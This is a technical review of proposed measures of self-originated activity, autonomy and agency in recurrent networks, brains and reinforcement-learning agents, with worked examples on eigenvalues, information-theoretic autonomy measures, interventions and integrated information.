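# Testing for agency in recurrent neural networks and brains: proposed signatures of self-originated activity

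## What it means for a network to originate its own activity

Brains respond to sensory input, but they also generate activity of their own. The same is true of recurrent neural networks, which are artificial networks with looped connections that let a unit's activity affect that same unit later. Activity is self-originated if its causes lie mainly inside the system over the period studied. Neuroscientists and artificial-life researchers have proposed measurable signatures of such activity, and some of these researchers treat the signatures as evidence of autonomy, or even of agency.

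Two model networks show the difference between echoing an input and generating activity. Maass, Joshi and Sontag (2007), in *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits*, start from models of cortical tissue with a rapidly fading memory. The trace of each input soon dies out, and what the circuit does next depends on the next input. The network in Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, has 100 units and four input channels, one for each of four rhythms, from theta (4–7 cycles per second, or Hz) up to gamma (30–50 Hz). A pulse on one channel lasts a tenth of a second, and then the input drops to zero. The network keeps up the selected rhythm for the remaining 4.4 seconds, until another pulse switches it to a new one. The pulse has no rhythm itself, so the network has to produce the oscillation that the pulse selects.

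When Maass and colleagues fed the output of trained neurons back into their circuits, the circuits' memory of past inputs no longer had to fade. They proved that, without noise, such a circuit can carry out any digital or analog computation on inputs that vary over time.

### State, input and noise

The state of a network is the activity of all its units at one moment. Input is whatever reaches those units from outside. One line then covers the echoing circuit and the oscillating network alike:

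next state = F(state, input) + noise

F is the rule that the wiring and the units implement together, and the noise term represents random variation. A feedforward network has no loops, so F passes activity only from earlier stages to later ones.

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this form to recordings from rats and split F into two parts. The autonomous dynamics are F with the input set to zero, F(state, 0), and the input-driven dynamics are the remainder, F(state, input) − F(state, 0). Their F gives the rate of change of the state. When F gives the next state, as above, the autonomous change is F(state, 0) minus the current state. "Autonomous" is a mathematical term here that also applies to a swinging pendulum, so it does not imply an autonomous agent.

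A single unit connected to itself can stay active after its input ends. Suppose its next activity is tanh(w·x + u), where x is its current activity, u is the input, w is the strength of the connection, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the unit starts at zero and receives one input pulse of size 1, its activity jumps to 0.76. With no further input, the activity then falls to 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 if w = 0.5, but climbs to about 0.96 and stays there if w = 2. This value is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances. A negative pulse would have sent the unit to another attractor at −0.96.

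This toy example already shows two complications. First, an input's effect depends on the unit's current state. A pulse of size 1 moves the w = 2 unit by 0.76 when it sits at zero but by only 0.04 when it sits at the attractor. Second, the loop sustains the activity, but the pulse determined which of the two values it sustains. The causes of the activity therefore lie inside the unit over the seconds after the pulse, but partly outside it over a period that includes the pulse.

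Estimating the two parts of F from data requires periods with input and periods without it. Luo and colleagues played rats randomly timed clicks, so that activity just after a click showed the effect of input and activity in the gaps showed the autonomous dynamics. But zero input in such an experiment means only that there were no clicks. If another brain region sends unrecorded signals during the gaps, the fitted model will attribute their effect to the autonomous dynamics or the noise.

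### What an eigenvalue says about persistence

The simplest F is linear. Leaving out the noise, it reads

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the list of activities at time t, u(t) is the input, the matrix A describes how the present state affects the next one, and the matrix B describes how the input affects it. When the input is zero, the next state depends only on A and the present state. Few real networks are linear, but a linear model can approximate a nonlinear network near a given state.

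A only rescales certain patterns of activity, and the eigenvalue λ of such a pattern is the factor by which each step multiplies it. After k steps the pattern has been multiplied by λᵏ, so a disturbance along it shrinks if |λ| is below 1, keeps its size if |λ| is exactly 1, and grows if |λ| is above 1. The time constant, −1/ln|λ|, is the number of steps a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives almost 100, so small differences near 1 change the time constant greatly. In the simplest case, A has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and each unit decays at its own rate. One of the networks in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* works this way.

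Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the pattern rotates as it shrinks or grows, and the network oscillates. In one of their trained networks, Yamaguti and Nakamura found two states at which the activity would stay constant if nothing disturbed it. Near each state, one oscillating pattern was unstable, with an eigenvalue of size 1.008 at 27.7 Hz for the first and 1.011 at 34.4 Hz for the second. At one step per millisecond, an eigenvalue of size 1.008 doubles a disturbance in about 87 milliseconds. Because tanh limits each unit's activity, the growth eventually stops and the network settles into a steady rhythm. Running the network for five seconds with neither input nor noise gave oscillations at 26.6 Hz or 32.0 Hz, depending only on the starting state. This is a very clear case of self-originated activity, since one can set the input to exactly zero in a simulation.

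*Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* reports that training pushed several eigenvalues of the recurrent weights above 1 in size in all five agents studied. These eigenvalues did not mean that the agents relied on long memories, since most of the timescales over which the networks integrated their stimuli were within about 12 time steps, or half a second, in a task that could last 300 steps.

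Persistence does not prove that there is a loop, either. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) shows that activity can outlast a stimulus by passing forward through a chain of states. In a chain of a hundred units, where each passes its activity to the next, a pulse leaves a trace for a hundred steps, even though every eigenvalue of the chain's matrix A is zero. The paper also shows that some networks with loops maintain activity this way, so we cannot tell how a network does it from the wiring diagram alone.

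Unmeasured input causes the opposite error. Suppose a unit keeps half its activity from one step to the next, so its eigenvalue is 0.5. A slow outside signal drives the unit, and this signal keeps 95 per cent of its own value at each step, plus a small random change. Someone who records only the unit and fits x(t+1) = A x(t) will get an eigenvalue of about 0.98 and a time constant of nearly 60 steps instead of 1.4, because the fitted eigenvalue reflects the slowness of the signal as well as the unit's own dynamics.

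Including the input in the model helps, but it isn't always enough. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys that switched between two tasks. Models in which the recurrent dynamics (A) changed with the task matched the recordings about as well as models in which the input weights (B) changed. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether two explanations can in principle be distinguished from the data.

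### Dependence measured in bits

Many proposed signatures don't use a fitted F. Researchers compute them from how often states occur together, using three quantities from information theory. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) explains these quantities with coin examples.

The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty about its state, where p is the probability of each state. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, which one yes-or-no question resolves. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is that reduction when Z is already known.

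If three fair coins always land the same way, any two of them share 1 bit of mutual information. Conditioning on the third coin reduces this to 0 bits, because its result already determines the other two.

Suppose the first coin represents a network's present state, the second its state a moment ago, and the third its surroundings. The past state predicts the present one perfectly, so the network appears to determine its own activity, but the past state adds no information once the surroundings are known. These results would be the same whether the surroundings drove the network or the network drove its surroundings, because mutual information is symmetric. Conditioning can also create dependence. If two fair coins are independent, and a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does, the first two share 0 bits of information on their own and 0.19 bits once the third is known.

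For the same reason, it matters whether a measure is observational or interventional. Observational measures are computed from activity recorded without disturbing the system, while interventional measures are computed by setting parts of the system to chosen states and seeing what follows. With the magic coins, an intervention would be turning one over by hand and looking at the other two.

Conditional mutual information can also measure a system's effect on its surroundings. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) uses it to measure how much information an action adds about the next observation, given the history so far. A value of zero means the action made no difference beyond what could already be predicted from the history.

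### Self-determination, closure and agency

Knowing what to compute still leaves open what one wanted to know. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared a large collection of candidate measures on small networks that had evolved to follow a path, and sorted them by three questions:

- Self-determination: how far does the system fix its own internal states?
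- Closure: is it an entity distinct from its environment?
- Agency: do its internal mechanisms, as opposed to outside influences, determine its actions?

A network can set its own internal states without using them to control its actions, or without being a single entity. For example, an inner loop may oscillate by itself while the motor units take their signals straight from the sensors, so the loop's states never affect the network's actions. Two unconnected oscillators, treated as one system, also need no outside input to set their states, but they are not a single entity. Albantakis points out that some measures of informational closure and of dynamical complexity may give similar results for independent modules and for a unified whole.

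*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a related distinction between how an act begins inside a system and how the system comes to have a boundary, two questions that need separate answers. Albantakis also uses "agency" in a fairly minimal sense that concerns only the causes of actions. Many accounts add further conditions, such as having goals.

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) began with two conflicting intuitions. Behaviour dictated by the surroundings seems to lack autonomy, like the winding path of an ant, which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained as a series of reactions to the terrain. But a robot that carries out a plan somebody else wrote looks like a puppet. Boden proposed that autonomy is a matter of degree, along three dimensions. The first is whether responses depend only on the present surroundings or also on inner mechanisms shaped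 by the creature's history. The second is whether those mechanisms are self-generated or imposed from outside. The third is whether the creature can reflect on them and modify them.

Albantakis labels Boden's dimensions self-determination, self-generation and self-modification. The first label is misleading, because Boden's dimension concerns how a creature responds to its surroundings, while Albantakis is concerned with how a system determines its own states. Boden warned in her later essay *Autonomy* that researchers' clarifications of the concept need not be equivalent, or even consistent.

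The rhythm network does well on the first of Boden's dimensions, since its current activity depends on a pulse that ended seconds ago. It only partly meets the criterion of self-generation. Yamaguti and Nakamura's training procedure rewarded the network for putting its power into the right frequency band, so the goal came from outside, but the procedure did not specify the internal mechanism, and different training runs arrived at different ones. The network shows no self-modification, because its weights do not change once training ends. A network whose connection strengths changed as it ran would do better, although part of that improvement depends on how the state is defined. If the connection strengths are counted as part of the state, F stays the same throughout.

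The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling their own actions and, through them, events in the world. Despite the similar name, it is a different subject from agency itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates this experience from the facts about who did what, because the two can differ. People sometimes feel they caused something they didn't, or cause something without feeling responsible for it. After damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, some patients have an "anarchic hand" that moves in response to nearby objects, and they experience the movements as involuntary.

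Psychologists often measure the sense of agency indirectly. In one common experiment, a person presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. People judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were, but not when the movement is passive. The method provides information about experience but does not identify what caused the keypress. It also has no obvious counterpart for artificial networks, because nobody has established that they have any experience to measure.

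### What a good test needs

A test for self-originated activity should first detect it in cases where it certainly exists. Simulations provide such cases because their builders know whether the activity is self-originated. Luo and colleagues tried their method on synthetic data before applying it to rats, and confirmed that it could distinguish between rival hypotheses about attractors.

A test for self-originated activity should also give a negative result when a network does not originate its activity. A circuit whose activity soon dies out is easy to reject. A feedforward chain and a unit with a slow hidden input are harder to reject, because their activity can last even though no loop sustains it. The usual negative examples for agency are simpler. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*,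 use the thermostat and the simple reflex. They sort systems into three classes: memoryless systems, systems with an internal state but fixed rules, and adaptive systems, whose rules change with their own activity. They consider adaptivity necessary but not sufficient for agency.

A thermostat is a useful negative example only if one says exactly which kind it is. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" as memoryless and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or fully off, as having a state. Both classifications can be right, because a thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to keep track of whether the heater is running, while one with a single threshold does not.

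Behaviour is not an adequate test of whether a network originates its own activity. Kagan and colleagues object that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, and that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* similarly argues that a model that treats a system as an agent can predict its behaviour well without explaining what causes it.

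Finally, whoever proposes a signature should say in advance what result would count against the claim. *A Matter of Time* (2026) does this for a suite of agency metrics. It argues that no metric suffices alone and that one of them can be high merely because a system is unstable. Another of its conditions, semantic closure, fails if the system does not produce or maintain the components that serve as its interpreters. Persistence can be tested by recording the slow signal that was driving the unit with the apparent eigenvalue of 0.98 and adding that signal to the model. The eigenvalue then drops to 0.5, and we have to abandon the claim that the unit was sustaining its own activity.

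## Autonomy measured from recorded activity

Someone who can record a system but not disturb it, and who has no model of its rule F, can still estimate how well the system's past predicts its next state. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) based their "tentative proposal" for measuring autonomy on this predictability. Their approach requires separating the system from its environment and recording both.

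Let S be the system's present state, E the environment's present state and S′ the system's next state. The two main measures are

A* = I(S′; S)

Aₘ = I(S′; S | E and the m environment states before it)

A* is the information, in bits, that the system's present state provides about its next state. Aₘ is the information it still provides once the environment's recent history is known. When m = 0, that history is only the environment's present state, E.

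Aₘ discounts whatever the environment's history already predicts, which makes sense for a system that cannot influence its environment but is a mistake for one that fully controls it. A* suits the second case. For example, suppose a one-bit clock flips between 0 and 1 at every step, and a lamp shows the clock's state one step late. The lamp's present state always matches the clock's next state, so the clock's own state adds nothing to the prediction and A₀ is zero, even though the clock drives the lamp. A* is correctly 1 bit.

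If the roles are reversed, so that the lamp alternates by itself and the system copies it one step late, the recordings are identical to the earlier ones. As with the three coins, we cannot tell from them which side is copying the other. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this ambiguity for systems and environments that influence each other, and defined a causal version of their measure for cases where the wiring is known. Albantakis later compared interventional measures of this kind on evolved agents.

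Measured autonomy also depends on the choice of m. Suppose the environment feeds coin tosses into a hundred-unit feedforward chain like the one described earlier. The chain's present state fixes 99 of the 100 bits in its next state, and the newest toss fixes the other. A* and A₀ are therefore both 99 bits, even though the network has no loops. Aₘ falls to zero only when m reaches 99, because the observer then knows every toss still in the chain. Bertschinger's 2009 research report for the Max Planck Society describes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory, and this chain's memory consists entirely of old input.

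### Information flow and closure

The total information that system and environment together give about the next state can be divided in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = A* + I(S′; E | S) = A₀ + I(S′; E)

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, interpret these as two ways of assigning credit. The first credits the system with everything its own state predicts and leaves the environment the remainder, while the second credits the environment first. They differ in how they assign information that both the system and the environment contain, and the recordings alone do not show which of the two deserves credit for it.

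The term I(S′; E | S) is the information flow from the environment, which measures how much the environment tells us about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state does. A system is informationally closed if this flow is zero. Closure does not require causal independence. The system that copies a regularly alternating lamp is closed, even though the lamp drives it, because its next state can be predicted from its current one.

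A system that ignores its surroundings is also closed, but trivially. Bertschinger and Olbrich therefore defined non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC:

NTIC = I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S) = A* − A₀

The same subtraction works with longer histories, using Aₘ. NTIC is high when the environment predicts the system's next state but the system's present state already contains most of the same predictive information. Its inventors thought it might show that a system models its environment, even if no one has found an explicit model inside the system.

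Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested this idea on a system that certainly learns. Its state is a tally of how often each outcome of a random source has occurred, which is all a Bayesian learner needs to keep to estimate the source's probabilities. They proved that the tally's NTIC, computed over all past observations, grows without limit. For a fair coin, their formula gives 1.7 bits after ten tosses and 3.4 bits after a hundred. The information flow stays at 1 bit per toss, so the learner never becomes closed.

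This result supports NTIC as a sign of modelling, but only in a minimal sense. Biehl and Kanai note that the update rule is that of a counter and doesn't refer to beliefs. A mechanical counter that nobody interprets as a learner would have the same NTIC. It would also have a growing A*, although past tosses fully determine its state.

### Four one-bit systems

Four systems, each with a single bit of state, make it easier to see what kind of behavior scores high on these measures. The clock flips at every step. The copy takes on the current state of its environment, which keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The exclusive-or system receives a fair coin toss from its environment at each step and flips only if the coin shows 1. The noise system ignores both its own state and its environment and picks a new bit at random. All values are in bits and are conditioned only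 on the current environment state.

| System | A* | A₀ | Flow from environment | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Internal noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clock gets the highest possible A* and A₀ for a one-bit system, though few people would call a clock autonomous. These values assume that the observer averages over many steps or does not know the starting phase. If the observer already knew the clock's state at a given step, there would be no uncertainty to reduce. Larger clocks score higher, and one with sixty positions reaches 5.9 bits. Krakauer and colleagues proved that neither A* nor A₀ can fall when a system expands to include variables from its environment, so differences in score between systems of different sizes partly reflect their sizes.

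The copy repeats the environment's state one step later, so A* measures how predictable the environment is. Its value is 0.53 bits, which is 1 bit minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty in a 90/10 choice. A₀ is zero because the environment's present state determines the copy's next state. An observer who did not record the environment would find 0.53 bits of apparent self-determination in a device that has none.

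The copy's A* also depends on its environment. With the same copying mechanism, A* is 0 if the environment is a series of coin tosses and 1 bit if the environment alternates regularly. Albantakis warns that values computed from observed activity depend on the task environment and are not intrinsic properties of the agent. Albantakis also warns that a large NTIC does not ensure a low information flow, and the copy has a good deal of both NTIC and information flow.

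In the exclusive-or system, A* and A₀ give opposite answers. The system's current state and the coming toss together determine its next state, but the current state alone doesn't help predict it, because the toss is as likely to flip the state as not. This kind of dependence, where two sources together provide information that neither provides alone, is called synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem for their measures, since neither the system nor the environment can be credited with the result by itself. Krakauer and colleagues expect NTIC to be high when system and environment interact synergistically, but their formula gives a negative value for this system (−1 in the table).

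Knowing more past tosses reduces the exclusive-or system's Aₘ only if they include every toss since a known starting state. An observer could then work out the present state from the tosses alone, and Aₘ would drop to zero.

The noise system scores zero on every measure, even though its activity comes entirely from inside, at least if we count the source of randomness as part of the system. The measures detect only activity that carries over from one state to the next, so unpredictability alone does not raise the scores, and a zero does not prove that the activity came from outside.

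Unpredictability can still raise Aₘ in a deterministic network, where the present state and the input fix the next state exactly. Albantakis shows that in such a network, when sensor readings are used to represent the environment, Aₘ equals the uncertainty that remains about the network's next state once the sensor history is known. A high value means that an observer who sees only the sensors would predict the network's next state poorly.

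### Autonomy by regression

Mutual information is hard to estimate for large systems. A network of a hundred on/off units has about 10³⁰ possible states, far more than any recording could sample. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, proposed a measure called G-autonomy that replaces the table of probabilities with two linear regressions. One predicts the system's next value from the environment's past, and the other also uses the system's own past. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of their prediction errors, then

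G-autonomy = ln(V₁ / V₂)

For a unit that keeps a fraction a of its activity at each step, receives its own random noise and has no relevant environment, G-autonomy equals −ln(1 − a²). This gives 0.29 for a = 0.5, 1.66 for a = 0.9 and 3.9 for a = 0.99. In this simple case, G-autonomy gives the same information as the size of the eigenvalue, and hidden input inflates both. If hidden input raises the apparent eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.98, the apparent G-autonomy rises from 0.29 to more than 3.

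The method adapts Granger causality, a statistical concept from economics. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the second series beyond what the second's own past provides. G-autonomy reverses this comparison and measures how much a system's own past improves predictions of the system beyond what the past of its surroundings provides. Transfer entropy makes the same comparison as Granger causality but uses uncertainty instead of prediction error. The information flow from the environment is an example of transfer entropy.

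Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, showed that Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy when the variables follow a joint normal distribution and both measures use natural logarithms. The factor of two arises because the entropy of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The same algebra makes G-autonomy twice Aₘ when both use the same histories. For the unit with a = 0.9, a G-autonomy of 1.66 corresponds to an Aₘ of 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits.

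The equivalence does not hold for all data. In the exclusive-or system, neither the system's state nor the toss correlates with the next state, so linear regression on them does not help predict it. G-autonomy is therefore 0, although A₀ is 1 bit.

Redundant variables cause another problem. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the example of an element that has an exact duplicate. If the duplicate counts as part of the environment, the element's own past adds nothing to the prediction of its future, and its G-autonomy disappears. Their multivariate version treats the two as one system, which is autonomous with respect to everything else. They also discuss a correction for unrecorded influences, but it works only if those influences affect all the recorded variables about equally, which rules out a hidden input that reaches only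 the system.

In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth applied G-autonomy to an agent-based model of predators and prey and reported that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. This fits the idea that evolved agents rely more on their own states, but it is weak evidence for the measure. Adaptation could also make an agent's movements smoother, and that greater persistence alone would raise G-autonomy.

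### Reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) tracked A*, A₀ and NTIC while such agents learned two tasks.

They also split the measures further with partial information decomposition. This method divides what two sources reveal about a target into information unique to each source, information they share and synergistic information. With the system's state and the environment's state as the sources, the relations are:

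- A* = unique to the system + shared
- A₀ = unique to the system + synergistic
- NTIC = shared − synergistic

The clock's 1 bit is unique information, the copy's 0.53 bits are shared, and the exclusive-or system's 1 bit is synergistic. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate these parts, but Ingel and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with two methods.

In the first task, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid in which food appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move, and uneaten food vanished with a probability of 0.04 or 0.1 per step. The agent could affect its environment by eating the food, so A* was the appropriate measure. The training method gave the agent no internal state, so the researchers constructed one from the set of corners the agent was heading toward. Using its location instead had given results that were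 hard to interpret.

NTIC and shared information rose as training progressed. Ingel and colleagues describe the autonomy measures inconsistently. They report a decrease in their results section, but in their discussion they describe an increase through most of training and a decrease at the end. They attribute the final decrease to the restrictions that optimal behaviour imposes. When food vanished with probability 0.04, the best policy was always to go after it, and the information unique to the agent ended at zero.

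Ingel and colleagues suggest that shared information might measure autonomy better than A* when an agent drives its environment. The grid task gives a reason to doubt this, because shared information can reflect either the agent's control over the food or the food's control over the agent. If an agent always heads for the food, the food's location determines its destination. The passive copy also has shared information but no unique information of its own.

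The second task used a recurrent network with a 32-unit memory. The agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1, earning 1 point for each correct symbol and losing 0.9 for each wrong one. On each pass, the environment hid the whole pattern with probability h. The agent's actions did not affect the pattern, so A₀ was the appropriate measure. The researchers trained 30 networks at each of 11 values of h from 0 to 1. Every 100 training steps they paused, recorded 600 time steps and sorted the memory's state into 15 bins.

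At the end of training, A₀ made up a small part of the total information about the next memory state when h was 0.5 or less, and most of it when h was higher. A₀ itself fell as h rose, but the total fell faster, so A₀'s share rose almost steadily. The conclusion that scarce observations produced more autonomous agents therefore depends on dividing A₀ by the total.

It is also unclear what A₀ measured here. The environment's state included the position in the pattern even when the agent could not see it. If an agent's memory contained only a three-step clock in time with the pattern, the position would determine the clock's next state, and A₀ would be zero. The measured A₀ must therefore come from something else in the memory, such as a trace of when the pattern was last visible, or from estimation error. Estimates from 600 samples can be too high when there are 1,350 possible combinations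 (15 bins for the present state, 15 for the next and 6 environment states).

Knowledge of the pattern should appear as shared information, and the results are consistent with this. In an example with h = 0.9, success rose from about two thirds, which an agent can achieve by always choosing 1, to nearly 100 per cent, and shared information rose with it. Across all the networks, shared information correlated more strongly with success at higher values of h.

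Ingel and colleagues then changed the task to test whether the measures predicted behaviour. In one test, they replaced visible symbols with the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Agents with more unique information in the original task tended to do better on this test, especially at high h, as expected if they relied on memory. This is the study's best evidence that the measures capture a real property of the agents, although it supports unique information more directly than it does A₀.

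The other test changed the pattern to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and went back to the old one when they could not, and the measures had no interesting relation to success. Averaging a measure over both situations hides the agents' switch between following their input and using their memory.

### Uses in other networks

Research on neural networks also uses these quantities for other purposes. *Quantifying and maximizing the information flux in recurrent neural networks* (2023) uses the mutual information between successive network states, which is the same quantity as A*. Its simplest example is a single neuron connected to itself. A positive connection makes the neuron tend to repeat its state, and a negative one makes it tend to flip. A* is 0.53 bits both for a neuron that repeats its state 90% of the time and for one that flips 90% of the time, so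 it does not distinguish persistence from regular alternation.

Large networks are difficult to measure, so for a network of 100 neurons, the paper estimates the memory from one state to the next using groups of five neurons. This estimate works only if the network is not in its deterministic regime, so it would not suit a network whose activity settles into a fixed cycle.

Sorting activity into bins, as Ingel and colleagues did, loses information about continuous states. Pakman and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) and applied it to recurrent networks trained on a generalized exclusive-or task. They measured the information that pairs of hidden units carried about the output and found that networks trained on the same task used different strategies. But their method handles only one-dimensional variables, so Ingel and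 colleagues could not use it for their agents' memory.

NTIC can also serve as a training objective. *Neural Coarse-Graining* (2016) shows that, for a network that turns an incoming signal into a simpler one, optimising NTIC amounts to making the simpler signal predict its own future. The output depends only on the input, so A₀ is zero and NTIC equals A*. Training can therefore raise A* in a system that only summarises its environment.

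In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) use bipredictability, a measure of how efficiently an agent's interaction with its environment makes the two predictable from each other. It cannot exceed 0.5, and they argue that an agent that responds to its environment must fall below this limit. In 21 trained control agents, the value was 0.33 ± 0.02. A monitor based on the measure detected 89.3 per cent of disruptions to the interaction, while monitoring the agents' rewards detected 44.0 per cent. The monitor uses only the exchange between agent and environment, so two agents with identical exchanges would get the same value even if one relied on internal memory and the other reacted only to its present input.

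## Interventions on small networks whose wiring is fully known

An experimenter who can flip both the clock and the lamp can find out which one drives the other, even though the recordings do not show it. If the clock drives the lamp, flipping the clock changes the lamp one step later, but flipping the lamp does not change the clock. In a simulated network, an experimenter can do this to every unit and, if the network is small enough, can put it into every possible state and see what follows.

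The network would never enter many of these states by itself. They are informative because the wiring determines what happens in every state, while a recording covers only the states that occurred. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) begins with two units that each receive input from both. The OR unit switches on if at least one of the two was on a step earlier, and the AND unit switches on if both were. The state with OR on and AND off is written 10, and once the pair enters it, it never leaves. A recording from then on contains only 10, so A* is zero. Setting the pair to each of the other states reveals the rest of the rule: 00 stays at 00, 11 stays at 11, and 01 moves to 10.

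Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, studied a less artificial network, a model of nine proteins that regulate cell division in yeast. The model ends each cycle in a fixed state and stays there until an outside signal restarts it. Even in this unchanging state, the analysis found 49 proteins and groups of proteins that constrained the network's past and future states. Earlier work had identified four proteins that steer the whole network to its end state if an experimenter holds them fixed. As a group, these four had no effect beyond their separate ones. Of the 49, 42 constrained the future of at least one of the four, while only 30 constrained any other protein. In this simplified model, the proteins best suited to outside control were therefore mostly ones that the network itself controls.

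Different wirings can lead to the same prediction. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) gives an example in which each unit imperfectly copies one other unit. When all the units are on, changing which unit copies which does not change the prediction for the next step.

### Effective information and the interventional Aₘ

Effective information, or EI, is the information that a system's present state provides about its next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. With a hat marking whatever the experimenter sets,

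EI = I(S′; Ŝ)

Effective information (EI) is A* calculated with chosen states instead of observed ones. For the OR/AND pair, two of the four starting states lead to 10, one leads to 00 and one leads to 11, so EI is 1.5 bits. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) expresses EI as determinism minus degeneracy. Randomness in the transitions reduces determinism, and degeneracy rises when different states lead to the same outcome. The pair has the full 2 bits of determinism but loses half a bit to degeneracy because 01 and 10 both lead to 10.

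The interventional form of Aₘ also sets the inputs:

Âₘ = I(S′; Ŝ | Ê and the m input states before it)

The experimenter chooses the inputs independently of the system's state, which removes any correlation between the two. Setting the lamp at random breaks the match that made A₀ zero for the clock that drives a lamp, and Â₀ is 1 bit. Â₀ remains zero for the system that copies a lamp, so the two arrangements now have different values.

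*Autonomy* acknowledges that interventions do not settle how to attribute synergy, the joint effect of a system and its input. The exclusive-or system has an Â₀ of 1 bit only because the measure treats the input as known. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* instead treats outside input as noise when calculating effective information (EI), which gives the same system an EI of zero. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) separates EI into unique and synergistic contributions, so the joint effect is labeled separately and not assigned to either the system or its input.

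Neither measure requires a loop. The hundred-unit feedforward chain still gets 99 bits on both.

### Measuring what caused a particular event

EI and Âₘ are averages over many states. To find out what caused one particular event, such as a motor switching on, Albantakis and colleagues defined a causal strength, α. For the state y of a single unit and a possible cause x one step earlier,

α = log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)]

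Here p(x) is the probability of x when all past states are equally likely, and p(x | y) is its probability once we know that y followed. If the OR unit is on, the past state cannot have been 00, which leaves three possibilities. The OR unit was already on in two of them, so the probability that it was on rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and α is 0.415 bits.

The actual cause is the set of units with the highest α, or the smallest such set if adding more units doesn't change α. When an AND gate with two separate inputs switches on, its cause is both inputs together. The gate being on raises the probability of their joint state from 1/4 to 1, so their α is 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for each input alone.

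The joint state of several units can have a cause of its own if we can infer more about the past from it than from the units separately. For a joint state, the formula compares p(x | y) with its value after cutting the link between cause and effect into independent parts, using the cut that loses the least information. If the OR/AND pair is at 10, the past state can't have been 00, because OR is on, or 11, because AND is off, so it was 10 with probability 1/2. Considered separately, the two units give that past state a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The joint state therefore adds log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits.

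### Integrated information and feedforward networks

Integrated information, Φ, measures how far a system's causal constraints on itself exceed those of its parts. It comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, but one can calculate it without accepting the theory. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* gives a simple early version:

Φ = I(S′; Ŝ) − Σ I(Pᵢ′; P̂ᵢ)

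The Pᵢ are the parts of the system under the division that loses the least information. Each unit of the OR/AND pair provides 0.31 bits about its own next state when the other unit is random. The pair has 1.5 bits of EI, so its Φ is 1.5 − 0.62, or 0.88 bits. Two unconnected pairs, each with 2 bits of EI, have 4 bits together but a Φ of zero.

By this formula the feedforward chain has a Φ of 1 bit, because dividing it anywhere cuts at least one link. Later versions of the theory give it a Φ of zero. Albantakis explains that these versions require every part of a system to have irreducible causes and effects in the rest, and the later stages of a chain never affect the earlier ones. Since feedforward networks have zero Φ by definition in these versions, finding more Φ in recurrent networks is not evidence that recurrence matters for autonomy.

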